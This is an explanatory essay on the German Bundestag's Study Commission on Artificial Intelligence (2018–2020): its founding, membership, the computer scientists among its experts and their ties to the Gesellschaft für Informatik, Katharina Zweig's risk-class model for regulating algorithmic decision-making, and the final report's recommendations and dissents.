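# The Gesellschaft für Informatik and the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

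## What was the Study Commission on AI, and how did computer scientists come to sit on it?

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) is the professional and scientific society of computer scientists in Germany, a private, non-profit association founded in 1969. People who work in computing at universities, companies, schools or public offices can join, as can firms and institutes. GI runs conferences and specialist groups and takes positions on computing policy, but it has no official role in making law.

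The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, that worked from September 2018 to October 2020. Several of its outside experts were computer scientists, which is GI's connection to the commission. A study commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a temporary body made up of members of parliament and experts that advises parliament. Its legal basis is § 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure. According to a Bundestag brochure, the purpose of these commissions is to prepare decisions on extensive and important subjects.

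A study commission can hear witnesses, collect evidence and write recommendations, but it cannot pass a law or oblige a minister to act. Its only firm duty is to report in time for the Bundestag to debate the result before the parliamentary term ends. If it cannot finish, § 56, as reprinted in the Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen*, requires an interim report, and the Bundestag then decides whether the work continues.

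When members of parliament debated the AI commission, some questioned whether it would influence policy. According to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), the verbatim record of the sitting, Petra Sitte of the Left party hoped that the results would not be filed away without any effect on policy. Martin Hebner of the right-wing AfD, who had worked on AI projects in a financial company, asked what a body due to report in 2020 could still settle. He later heckled another speaker by calling out "occupational therapy". Anna Christmann of the Greens supported the commission but did not want the government to use it as an excuse to delay measures it had already announced. Tankred Schipanski of the Christian Democrats answered that work on those measures would continue in parallel and that the government would present a national AI strategy that autumn. The commission would therefore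 be advising on a policy whose first version appeared almost as soon as the commission started work.

### From the motion to the report

The two governing groups, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), proposed the commission. In a paper of May 2018, the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian members of the CDU/CSU group, announced a joint motion for June and a decision before the summer break. The commission's planned title then referred to "social responsibility and economic potential". By June, the liberal FDP and the Left had joined as sponsors, and the title referred to economic, social and ecological potential. Christmann attributed the broad mandate to good talks between the groups, although the Greens were not among the sponsors.

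Sources give two dates for the commission's founding. The English executive summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020) gives 26 June 2018. In a press release of 28 June, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion wrote that the Bundestag was setting up the commission "today". According to the plenary record, the vote took place on 28 June, with all the parliamentary groups in favour. The earlier date is almost certainly that of the printed motion, number 19/2978. The four groups that tabled it also tabled the next motion in the series, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), which proposed a separate commission on vocational training and is dated 26 June.

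The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble attending, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Its members presented their findings in a livestream on 28 September 2020. The commission formally ended on 28 October 2020, when its chair, Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, handed Schäuble the final report, as shown in a photograph in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020).

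Between those dates the commission had to reach a common understanding of the technology, study its present and future effects on different parts of society, and develop recommendations for lawmakers. The motion also asked it to identify where the state needed to act at national, European and international level. The recommendations had little force on their own, and members could only press the government to adopt them. Halfway through the commission's work, on 18 December 2019, three project groups published summaries of their provisional results. Members then used a parliamentary question to urge the government to include the recommendations in its AI strategy as quickly as possible.

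### Nineteen and nineteen

The commission had 38 members, of whom 19 were members of parliament and 19 were outside experts. That was more than double the maximum of nine experts that § 56 recommends in addition to the members the parliamentary groups send from their own ranks. The experts were full members of the commission, which also invited many other specialists to individual meetings.

Six project groups did most of the detailed work, covering AI in the economy; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and the media. Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one project group. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members of the commission who compiled a reader from its final report, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. The full commission had reached only its eighteenth meeting by February 2020, so the project groups must account for most of that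 total. The final report also included chapters on subjects common to all six fields, such as data, law and ethics, and ran to about 800 pages.

Because of the pandemic, the commission met by video conference and in hybrid sessions from spring 2020. It dropped its planned focus groups and a delegation trip to Russia and Finland. That spring it also opened an online platform where citizens could discuss AI with each other and with the members.

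### The argument over closed doors

The groups agreed on the commission but not on whether all its meetings should be public. The Greens moved an amendment to require this. Christmann argued that people would accept a technology only if they trusted it, and that trust needed a debate across society, which a commission meeting behind closed doors could not provide. The Left, although a sponsor of the main motion, voted for the amendment, as did the AfD and one member of the FDP. It failed, and Lisa Brüßler, reporting in the parliamentary weekly *Das Parlament*, attributes the defeat to the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD.

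The quarrel carried over into the commission. The day after its first meeting, one of the new experts, Aljoscha Burchardt, discussed it on a panel at the conference of FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. The moderator was Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokeswoman of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, who had sat on an earlier study commission. In the transcript, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich 2019), Burchardt reports that the Greens were still pressing for every session to be open and that nobody opposed publicity in principle. He said he often agreed with the Greens, but not on this, because members sometimes needed to talk a matter through first. Politicians might have to reveal their positions, and as a scientist he had to be able to say something without his boss following it on television.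 He pointed out that nobody sits in when Coca-Cola works out its marketing strategy, though he conceded that the commission was not Coca-Cola. He was content with a public session every so often, or once the members had agreed on what to tell the outside world.

In response to that last point, Kurz doubted whether one would want to compare a business with the Bundestag. She did not develop this into a full argument for open sessions, and then asked which parliamentary group had put Burchardt on the commission.

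Burchardt's remark about his boss is a better argument than the one about Coca-Cola, because an expert who depends on an employer may well speak more freely in private. But he also told the panel that his institute had no basic funding and relied on grants and industry contracts, and he expected the commission to discuss research funding. Outsiders had a legitimate interest in hearing what experts in that position asked for.

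The commission held some of its discussions in public and others behind closed doors. For 1 April 2019, the Bundestag (2019) scheduled the project groups' reports for the closed part of the meeting, along with the chair's account of her talks with the groups' lead members. For 3 June, the Bundestag (2019) scheduled a public expert discussion on AI and ethics. The agenda for 10 February 2020 opened roughly the first two hours of a two-and-a-half-hour meeting to the public, with talks on bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms (Bundestag, 2020). One of the speakers was Katharina Zweig, a member of the commission. The commission also put the experts' presentations from its meetings online. Outsiders could therefore follow the presentations, but they had no access to the negotiations between members. An individual expert's position is easiest to trace in a public talk or in a dissenting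 opinion, which members could have printed in the report when they disagreed with a passage.

### How an expert got a seat

Burchardt replied to Kurz that the FDP had proposed him, that he belonged to no party, and that he sat on the commission as a scientist answerable to himself. Kurz confirmed from her own experience that experts are formally independent. She added that a parliamentary group generally names each expert, and that every group in the Bundestag gets its share.

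Seven of the 19 experts sat for CDU/CSU, four for the SPD, and two each for the AfD, the FDP, the Left and the Greens, according to the Bundestag's membership list of June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

Sixteen days before the first meeting, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018) named the party's four experts: the roboticist Sami Haddadin; Lothar Schröder, from the executive board of the trade union ver.di; Lena-Sophie Müller of the network D21; and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen of the digital policy association D64. A parliamentary group could have picked someone from GI's leadership in the same way, but GI, like ver.di, had no seat of its own and could not send anyone itself.

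Schröder's case shows that a seat belonged to the person who held it. He kept his when he left the ver.di board in September 2019, and he was still on the commission the following June.

The parliamentary groups also decided how their experts took part. In each project group, the FDP, the Left and the Greens had one full member and one deputy. The FDP gave both of its experts full places. The Left and the Greens reserved their full places for members of parliament and entered their experts as deputies. So Zweig, who sat for the Left, is listed only as a deputy, while Burchardt is a full member in two project groups.

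### The computer scientists

Seven of the experts matter most here: six who work in computer science or close to it, and Haddadin as a roboticist.

| Expert | Field and employer | Parliamentary group | Project groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katharina Zweig | Computer science, algorithmic decision-making; Technical University of Kaiserslautern | The Left | State, media (deputy in both) |
| Hannah Bast | Computer science, algorithms; University of Freiburg | Greens | Health, mobility (deputy in both) |
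| Antonio Krüger | Computer science; Saarland University and DFKI | CDU/CSU | Health; work, education and research |
| Aljoscha Burchardt | Computational linguistics; DFKI | FDP | Economy, media |
| Wolfgang Ecker | Chip design; Infineon | CDU/CSU | Economy, mobility |
| Boris Hollas | Theoretical computer science; HTW Dresden, a university of applied sciences | AfD | Health; work, education and research |
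| Sami Haddadin | Robotics; Technical University of Munich | SPD | Health; work, education and research |

Every parliamentary group had at least one of the seven. Four of them worked on health, counting Bast's place as a deputy. Zweig was the only one in the project group on the state, which examined public administration and security. Her research made her an obvious choice. She and her team at the Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern study algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, software that scores or classifies people or things to prepare or make decisions about them. Before the 2017 federal election, she had worked with the organisation AlgorithmWatch and several state media authorities to examine how far Google tailors its results to the user. In searches for politicians, two users' result lists differed on average by only one or two links.

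DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, had the most visible presence among the seven. Krüger directed its Innovative Retail Laboratory, and Burchardt worked on language technology at the center. They joined the commission through two different parliamentary groups, so even DFKI was connected to it through individuals rather than a delegation.

The documents on the appointments show no comparable link to GI. Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018) describes Zweig's university, laboratory and research. The Saarland Informatics Campus' *Professor Antonio Krüger is appointed to the “Artificial Intelligence” Inquiry Commission* lists Krüger's chair, his laboratory and the media informatics degree programme he founded. The SPD introduced Haddadin as one of Germany's leading robotics researchers. When asked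 on the panel whom he represented there, Burchardt mentioned the FDP and his independence. The Bundestag's list gives only names and parliamentary groups for Bast, Ecker and Hollas.

Membership, fellowship or office in GI is not among the reasons given in the documents for any of the seven appointments. Several of the seven may still have been members, as many German computer scientists are, because press offices seldom list the societies a professor belongs to. Zweig may also have held a GI Junior Fellowship, a distinction for younger researchers, but the notice of her appointment does not establish whether she did.

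The phrase "GI members on the commission" can therefore mislead. An expert's GI membership, where it can be shown, was a professional affiliation, like a university post. It did not make the expert GI's delegate, because a parliamentary group had chosen the expert, who had no duty to report to GI or vote on its behalf. Zweig's proposals were her own, and GI's position has to come from GI's own statements.

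## What did Katharina Zweig argue in the commission?

At the commission's first closed retreat, on 14 October 2018, Zweig argued that only a small number of algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems need technical regulation, namely those that judge people or things close to people. She was most concerned about the ones among these that learn their rules from data. She recalls this talk in *Black Box Analysen zur Kontrolle von ADM-Systemen*, her handout for a second talk in January 2019.

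Zweig's papers for the commission are about AI as a judge, an interest that goes back to the commission's first days. At the opening meeting, Schäuble spoke of an AI that would write poetry and would reward and punish. In *Wer soll richten*, her slides for a talk the next day, Zweig (2018) reduced this to two fears that rhyme in German, that AI will write (dichten) and that AI will judge (richten).

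Krafft and Zweig (2019) make the argument most fully in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report that the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) published. They explain that an ADM system assigns each person a single number, either a score, such as a credit rating, or the code for a category, such as a no-claims class in car insurance. In some systems experts write the rules that produce the number, and in others a learning procedure derives them from past cases. Krafft and Zweig think it is nearly always the learning procedure and its rules that need checking.

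One of their examples is a test for the early detection of Alzheimer's and other neurological diseases, sold by the Canadian start-up Winterlight Labs. Its training data came from native English speakers with a particular dialect. Those who had Alzheimer's struggled to find words, so the software associated short pauses with the disease. It later flagged people who paused only because they were less familiar with English or the dialect. No programmer had written that rule, so reading through the design would not have revealed it.

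### Why regulate so few systems?

Zweig's main reason was that unnecessary regulation would hold back innovation. Krafft and Zweig add that supervision ties up resources in firms and public authorities, and that for many systems it would achieve nothing. A customer who gets poor clothing suggestions notices after a few and can go to another shop. The shop loses money on bad suggestions, so it has its own reason to improve them.

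This claim is only about technical regulation, meaning duties that concern the software itself. Krafft and Zweig expected that AI at work would also raise questions of data protection and labour law, and that people whose jobs changed would need retraining.

Zweig told the retreat that many ADM systems were faulty, especially where developers tried to predict vague social concepts such as trust or being educated. She thought this was because many different people are involved in building and using such a system and have no established way of communicating with each other. Krafft and Zweig cite COMPAS, software that American courts and prisons use to assess offenders. According to an earlier study by Krafft, its predictions are wrong for 80% of the offenders it rates as having a high risk of violent reoffending.

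The argument that broader regulation would hinder innovation is plausible, but neither paper estimates what such regulation would cost. Zweig's one cost estimate, for monitoring Google's search engine from outside, is €75,000 a year, which would hardly burden innovation. The argument is stronger against the heavier duties in her scheme, such as giving supervisors access to training data and code.

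### Testing a system from outside

Black-box analysis is the lightest form of technical control in Zweig's scheme. Software engineers had long tested programs this way, and Krafft and Zweig credit the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos with applying the method to the public scrutiny of algorithms in 2014.

The tester treats the system as a calculation whose mechanism is unknown but whose behaviour anyone can observe. She feeds in data and records the result, then repeats this with altered data, if possible changing only one input at a time. After enough rounds she can try to describe mathematically how the result depends on each input. To find out whether a job site treats older users differently, for example, she could compare the advertisements shown to pairs of profiles that differ only in age.

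Such testing takes more access than an ordinary user has. In her handout, Zweig asks for unlimited, anonymous queries, so that the provider cannot recognise the test and respond to it specially. The tester must also know the exact format of the inputs and outputs. Simulated users are enough for many questions, provided the tester can create as many undetectable fake accounts as needed. Where results depend on a person's history with the service, the tester may need real users to donate their data, and an interface for collecting only the relevant part.

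With that access, a tester can check an operator's claims about the quality of its decisions and detect unequal treatment of groups. This gives the tester a statistical forecast of how the system will probably behave. Krafft and Zweig say that the method cannot give complete certainty, and they do not consider it sufficient for the riskiest permitted systems.

Zweig preferred it to publishing source code, which she called unhelpful and often harmful, because publication can damage a business and make a system easier to manipulate. Krafft and Zweig give the example of France, which released its income tax software in 2017. The code had over 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions, and was written in an in-house language called "m". The authorities had not released the compiler needed to run it, so researchers could not test the program until participants in a hackathon wrote one. Krafft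 and Zweig do want supervisors to be able to inspect the code of high-risk systems, but specialists would do this confidentially, so the objection about manipulation hardly applies.

### The Google test of 2017

Zweig's practical example was the study of Google search before the 2017 federal election. The activist Eli Pariser had warned in 2011 of "filter bubbles", in which personalised services show people only news that fits their politics. He relied on anecdotes, such as a talk in which he showed two people's results for "Egypt" that looked very different. Zweig points out that three of the four or five ordinary search results were the same. She told the commission that nobody had measured how much Google personalised its results.

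The state media authorities paid for the project, and *Spiegel Online* was its media partner. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google at set times for nine politicians and seven parties and sent the first page of results to a central database. People downloaded the plug-in 4,384 times, and the project collected almost six million result lists. For each pair of users who had searched for the same term at the same time, the researchers counted the links that appeared in one list but not in the other.

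The smallest difference was one or two links, for politicians. For parties the average was three to four, but many of those links were regional. A user in Berlin, for example, saw a link to the SPD's Berlin branch, while one in Kaiserslautern saw a link to the local branch there. Without the regional links, the average fell to about two for all parties except the AfD (2.9) and the CSU (2.7).

Krafft and Zweig concluded that Google personalised too little to create a filter bubble in Pariser's sense. That is a reasonable interpretation of the results for these searches, but it does not settle the question for Google in general. The participants were self-selected volunteers, and the plug-in covered only 16 search terms. Counting unshared links also ignores their order, so two lists with the same links in reverse order would count as identical. Krafft and Zweig made their conclusion conditional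 on continuous tests with representative users and a wide variety of searches, which a single study before an election could not provide.

Zweig used the project to show that such monitoring was affordable. The whole study cost about €120,000, including €45,000 for software that others could reuse and €60,000 for staff time. She estimated that a year of continuous monitoring would cost €75,000 once the method was settled. She argued that one of the state media authorities could hire a data scientist for the job, and that Germany would not need a new supervisory body.

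### The risk model

Zweig used a chart with two axes, which she had already shown at the October retreat, to decide what kind of control each system needs. One axis measures the harm that wrong decisions could do. The other measures how easily the person affected can get a second opinion or challenge the result. Risk rises with the possible harm, and it rises further when the person can do neither.

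Krafft and Zweig assess harm by adding up the damage to individuals and then considering whether society suffers any damage beyond that total. A false news story in a social media feed wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, but millions of such stories could damage trust in government or in democracy.

A second opinion can come from a competitor that uses a different system, or from a human. Some German states already process income tax returns automatically. A taxpayer cannot switch to another tax office but can object, and an official then reviews the case, which lowers the risk.

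The position on the chart gives a class from 0 to 4. Each class includes the duties of those below it.

| Class | Duties added in this class | Example from Krafft and Zweig |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No standing duties; tests only if someone suspects harm | Personalised clothing advertisements |
| 1 | State the quality measure, the learning method and the system's role in the decision; provide an interface for black-box analysis | Google search, as long as it personalises little |
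| 2 | State which training and input data the system uses and where they come from; let supervisors recalculate its quality | Personalised job advertisements |
| 3 | Give supervisors the training data; let them repeat the training or inspect the code; use only explainable methods | Choosing which voters see which election advertisements |
| 4 | Use no learning system, unless a provable benefit outweighs the risk | China's planned citizen score, in the highest-risk corner of the chart |

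The restriction to explainable methods in class 3 is severe. Krafft and Zweig named linear regression, logistic regression and single decision trees as methods that most AI researchers would accept as explainable if the data were not too complex. They excluded neural networks based on the state of research at the time, but noted that researchers were trying to make trained networks explainable.

Zweig assumes the worst about systems that outsiders cannot examine. She placed Facebook's news feed in at least class 2, although nobody had shown that it was more personalised than Google's results. The feed was hard to examine because users would have had to hand over all of it even if researchers wanted only the political advertisements, and Facebook did not allow unlimited fake accounts. Zweig's approach gives companies a reason to open their systems to testing, but it can also count against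 a platform for a sensible rule, such as the ban on fake accounts, which she concedes Facebook had good reasons to impose. An interface for targeted data donations would get round the problem.

### Clothes and jobs

A clothing recommender and a job-matching system can use the same learning method, which compares a person with earlier users and sorts a list of items accordingly. But Zweig puts the two systems two classes apart in her model.

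A wrong clothing suggestion does almost no harm, and customers can get other suggestions from any other online shop. The recommender therefore falls into class 0, and its operator need not disclose anything in advance. If someone then suspects that it shows one group of customers more expensive goods than another, a consumer organisation or supervisory authority would calculate the average price for each group and test whether the difference could be due to chance. If it could not, the system might move up to class 1, and the operator would have to provide an interface for further tests.

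Krafft and Zweig put personalised job advertisements in class 2 mainly because a site might show certain jobs only to young people, which could be unlawful age discrimination. The operator would have to list the characteristics it uses, so that a supervisor could look for age and gender and for data that indirectly reveal them, such as purchases from a chemist's shop, which can indicate a customer's gender. The operator would also have to supply enough of its results for the supervisor to recalculate the quality figures. When Krafft and Zweig checked the job site StepStone against these duties, they found no published information on its data or its quality measure.

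In a later version of the model, software that ranks job applicants belongs in the same class. An applicant has no right to the job, but she can expect the employer not to reject her because of her gender or ethnicity. In principle, she can get a second opinion by applying elsewhere. That protects her less if the other employers have bought the same software, so Krafft and Zweig wanted competing providers to use different systems.

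### Objections and replies

The most obvious difficulty is that one piece of software can fall into several classes. Krafft and Zweig accept this and classify each use rather than the software itself. The class can depend on the audience alone. The writer James Bridle had noticed that YouTube's autoplay function led from videos for toddlers to clips with cryptic titles, apparently spliced together at random. An adult can click away from such a clip but a toddler cannot, so the same recommendations carry a higher risk for toddlers.

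Krafft and Zweig conclude that an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect German cars, would not work, because nobody can approve an ADM system without knowing where its owner will use it. Their argument is convincing where each use has its own operator. YouTube is a harder case because the same service reaches both adults and toddlers. Its operator would presumably have to meet the stricter duties for everyone or run a separate service for children.

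People may also disagree about where a system belongs on the chart. Krafft and Zweig admit that the Chinese government would see great benefits in its citizen score and would rate the harm much lower than they did. They propose workshops in which consumer advocates, companies, politicians and lawyers place systems on the chart together and largely agree by the end. This is the weakest of their replies, because participating companies would have an interest in a low classification, and Krafft and Zweig don't say who decides if the participants cannot agree.

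A third dispute was with GI. In a 2018 study for the government's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, GI had called for operators to register all ADM systems with a supervisory body. Krafft and Zweig saw no general need to register class 0 systems and would consider registration only from class 3 upwards. They also thought the study distinguished too little between levels of risk. But they referred readers to GI's descriptions of audit methods and backed its proposal for an agency for ADM systems.

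Krafft and Zweig do not fully answer one argument for GI's proposal, which is that without a register, a supervisor learns of a harmful class 0 system only if someone becomes suspicious. Their own report contains a case in which the danger was easy to miss. In a survey, 35% of Ryanair passengers who had not paid for seat selection sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. This seemed only an annoyance until the Royal Aeronautical Society considered evacuations, in which separated family members may move towards each other and against the flow to the exits. Krafft and Zweig use the case to show that an analyst must look at the whole setting, but it also shows that a system can pass as harmless for a long time when nobody has a duty to examine it.

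### The public session and the revised model

The commission discussed risk classes in a public session on 10 February 2020. By then the Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body appointed by the federal government, had recommended its own risk classes. The agenda of the Bundestag (2020) lists Zweig first among five speakers. The others were Roberto Zicari of the Z-Inspection initiative, Rebekka Weiss of the digital industry association Bitkom, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch and Lina Ehrig of vzbv. AlgorithmWatch had been Zweig's partner in the Google study, and vzbv had published her report with Krafft. The agenda records the topic and the names but not the arguments. Zweig set out her model in papers from before and after the session.

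*How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, a later paper by Krafft, Zweig and König, kept the five classes and the axis for harm but replaced the one for second opinions. The journal *Regulation & Governance* accepted it on 5 October 2020, a week after the commission had presented its findings. GI lists the article on one of its project websites, a small sign of the professional contact between GI and Zweig's group.

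The new axis comes from economics, where a "principal" relies on an "agent" who knows more and may have other interests. Here the principal is the person whom the system assesses, even if she never asked for its services. Agency loss is the gap between what the system does and what it would do if it met her legitimate expectations. Krafft and colleagues see more scope for such a loss when:

- people have no real choice of system or cannot easily switch, as with systems that the state uses;
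- they cannot judge from the visible result whether the system serves their interests;
- the system is complex enough to learn in ways that nobody foresaw;
- no human being checks the decision.

The question of a second opinion remains mainly in the points about choice and human checks. The axis now also includes a point about visible results, which explains the difference between clothes and jobs better than the older version did. A customer can tell whether she likes a jacket by looking at it, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from the rejection whether her gender played a part.

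Krafft and colleagues also refined the idea of harm by counting the errors that a better system would have avoided, since any decision-maker gets some cases wrong. No audit can settle which errors are worse, because that is a question of values. Software that predicts reoffending, for example, can keep a harmless person in prison or release a dangerous one. The article's example for class 3 is software that looks for breast cancer in scans, where a missed tumour can be fatal and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary mastectomy. It mentions autonomous weapons for class 4.

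The article describes the boundaries between classes as fluid and leaves individual cases to regulators. This makes clear how much depends on judgement, but it limits what a parliament could copy into law, because a company needs to know in advance which duties apply to it.

Krafft and colleagues discuss the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as the European Commission did not propose its AI Act until April 2021. They found the regulation too vague about which safeguards suit which system. Its article on automated decisions covers only those made entirely by machine, so a company might escape it by adding a token human check. In the 2019 report, Krafft and Zweig had already asked for a single general law on ADM systems, with details for each field, instead of separate rules in consumer, labour and tax law.

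## What did the final report say about controlling AI, and where did the computer scientists disagree?

The Study Commission wanted special requirements only for high-risk AI applications, enforced by the authorities that already supervise each sector. Its members disagreed on whether the law should sort AI systems into risk classes beforehand.

The final report, Bundestag paper 19/23700, appeared on 28 October 2020. Röspel (2020) wrote that day in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes argued for two years. Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them alongside the agreed text. In the general report, which covers subjects common to all fields, the chapters on data, discrimination and AI-specific risk management together fill only about 15 of the roughly 800 pages.

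### A term without a definition

The commission explained the term AI but deliberately did not define it. According to the Bundestag's English summary, critics kept objecting that the term was awkward, emotionally charged and raised exaggerated hopes and fears. The report describes AI systems as "intelligent systems" of hardware or software that people design to solve complex problems. This description is circular and would cover much ordinary software.

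The commission chose a narrower scope for its own work. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, "AI system" means a system that people configure at the start and that then learns from data how to perform its task. The term therefore excludes software that scores people by expert-written rules, although such software is an ADM system in Zweig's sense. The commission also limited itself to systems already in use or realistic within a few years.

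This was a sensible way to get 38 people started, but it would not work for a statute, which has to state what software it covers.

### Traceability and checks for discrimination

The commission asked for AI systems to be traceable, meaning that people can follow how a result came about. It was strictest about public administration, where it derived the requirement from Article 19 of the constitution, the Basic Law, which entitles citizens to have a court review what the state does to them. If an official has discretion, the court must know the considerations behind the decision. Older expert systems, which apply written rules, could supply these, but neural networks could not, so the commission ruled out opaque systems for such decisions. An authority could fully automate a decision only where a statute expressly allowed it and prescribed the outcome once certain conditions were met.

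No statute covered the remaining case, in which an official receives a recommendation from an AI system and then decides in person. The commission reasoned that if officials usually follow the recommendation, it may itself burden the citizen and need a legal basis. Nobody knew how often officials contradicted such systems, so the commission called for studies. This was a better answer than simply requiring a human signature, which Krafft and colleagues feared could become a token check.

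The commission was milder toward companies. It wanted enough transparency for consumers and employees, but in a form that was practical for business and did not hinder innovation. The project group on the economy suggested that developers check whether another method, such as symbolic AI, could do the same job more transparently. It considered hybrid systems that learn decision trees promising. Decision trees are also among the few methods that Krafft and Zweig would have allowed in their class 3.

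The commission saw no urgent need for new liability law, but it wanted standards to make processes inside AI systems traceable, so that people could prove what had happened.

The recommendation on discrimination came from the project group on the state, in which Zweig was a deputy. Authorities that use ADM systems in ways that affect fundamental rights, for example in access to social benefits, should regularly check both the machine's result and the official's final decision for discrimination. Comparing the two would also show whether officials correct the machine's results or copy them. Authorities could do much of this checking with a black-box analysis. The duty would have applied only to systems that the state develops and uses. For software in general, the commission recommended helping developers apply existing research on detecting discrimination, without requiring them to do so.

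### Research money and computing at school

Computer scientists had a more direct interest in research funding. The commission thought that Europe was level with the United States and China, depending on the data used, but that Germany had a lot of catching up to do in cutting-edge research, partly because of pay and working conditions. It wanted Germany and its European partners to invest far more, though the summary doesn't say how much. It also wanted universities and research institutions to have permanent capacity for basic research on algorithms, systems, hardware and software. For people like Burchardt, whose institute depended on grants and contracts, permanence mattered as much as the amount.

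According to the general report, the state should define the values that guide AI research and pay for "missions" with social goals. The commission also supported a professional ethics for software developers, which Schröder and Röspel identify as a demand of ver.di, and a model university curriculum for writing AI software that uses less energy.

The commission recommended teaching AI skills to both girls and boys from school onwards, and preparing teachers to interest girls in the subject. The project group on the economy went further, describing a 2030 in which computing and data science have long been school subjects. The recommendations selected for the summary mention AI mainly as a topic for mathematics, science and technology classes and do not call for computing as a compulsory subject. The Bundestag could not have made it compulsory, because the federal states run the schools.

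### The dispute over risk classes

In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission had proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The assessment would take into account the people and procedures around the software. Each higher level would add duties to those of the level below.

| Level | Potential for harm | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
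| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, later checks by supervisors |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Also continuous supervision through a live interface |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Partial or complete ban |

Zweig's model also had five classes, but its duties rested on disclosure and testing, without a general approval stage.

The Study Commission did not adopt the five levels. It recorded that sorting AI systems into risk classes generally and in advance was "controversial" among its members, but the summary does not name the people on either side. The commission recommended reviewing existing sector rules and adding requirements where AI creates additional risks, with sector authorities doing most of the supervising. In the chapter on risk management, it also warned against placing all AI systems under suspicion. It would restrict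 requirements to high-risk applications and match transparency requirements to how critical the system is in the particular use.

The best argument for general classes is that sector rules leave gaps. Medical devices and cars have to pass an approval procedure, but no comparable authority inspects social media feeds or software that ranks job applicants. Equal treatment law applies to employers who use such software, but it only helps applicants who already suspect discrimination. With classes fixed in advance, operators would have to disclose information before anyone complains. Companies that sell to several sectors would also know what to expect. The lowest level would expressly exempt harmless systems, which answers much of the worry about general suspicion.

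Opponents could reply that the risk depends on how a system is used, and that a legislator cannot foresee every use. Krafft and Zweig had themselves shown that the same video recommendations are riskier for toddlers than for adults. Existing laws also already applied to AI. The report lists data protection, civil, competition, copyright, labour and equal treatment law, as well as special rules for fields such as medical devices and road traffic. A medical regulator already understands how a missed diagnosis harms a patient, while a new AI authority would have to learn this, and the manufacturer would then answer to both.

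There was also an economic argument against additional duties, which might have discouraged companies from adopting AI. Only 6% of German companies used it in 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020). But the report also cites a survey for the economics ministry in which 75% of companies called AI irrelevant to them, so fear of regulation probably didn't hold most of them back.

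The argument for sector rules is convincing only where a competent authority exists. The commission's own compromise also requires classification. If requirements apply only to high-risk applications, someone has to decide which applications those are, and this creates two classes. The project group on the economy liked the idea of an international classification for AI products, similar to the energy label on a refrigerator. The remaining dispute was whether the legislator should define the classes beforehand and for all sectors at once.

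Despite the quarrel, the two commissions had fairly similar views on supervision. The Data Ethics Commission also wanted to rely on existing authorities, supported by a national competence centre.

The Study Commission's position was closest to that of the European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), a white paper published nine days after the public session on risk classes. The white paper mentioned the German five-level proposal but suggested binding requirements only for high-risk AI. As a rule, an application would count as high-risk if both the sector and the particular use were risky. The Study Commission asked Germany to help develop the white paper into a uniform European strategy, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments among the possible tools.

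Members could read this compromise in very different ways. Schröder compared the report with 21 demands of his union and found full agreement on 15, including a binding check for dangers before any AI system goes into use. An opponent of risk classes could cite the same report's promise to burden only a few applications.

### Who signed which dissent

The seven experts from computing and robotics did not vote as a bloc. The Bundestag's summary names the signatories of three dissenting opinions, including two of the seven, Wolfgang Ecker and Antonio Krüger. Both signed a CDU/CSU dissent on data and law, and another on the chapter "People and Society" and the recommendations on media markets.

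The same eight members of parliament signed both of these dissents, but six experts signed the one on data and only four of them signed the one on the media. Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist, and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, a media economist, did not sign the media dissent. Experts evidently did not have to follow their parliamentary group on every point, so it is fair to treat the signatures of Ecker and Krüger as their own decisions.

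The dissent on data covers a chapter of the summary and a chapter of the general report that share a passage on data protection. In that passage, the majority wanted to preserve the balance between data protection and innovation in the General Data Protection Regulation, and to examine whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should be a crime. The media dissent covers the part of the report on media markets, where the summary calls for a digital tax on platforms' AI-based services. Judging by where the dissents apply, the group probably objected to these passages, neither of which is about risk classes.

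Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo, who studies the world of work, signed the Left's dissent on business and work. Zweig did not, but this need not mean that she disagreed with them. According to the Bundestag's list, Butollo was Tatti's deputy in one project group and Zweig was Anke Domscheit-Berg's deputy in another, so the dissent may have been outside her field. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), an interim summary, notes an earlier disagreement over business policy in a footnote, which says that an unnamed minority wanted to fund only AI that serves the common good.

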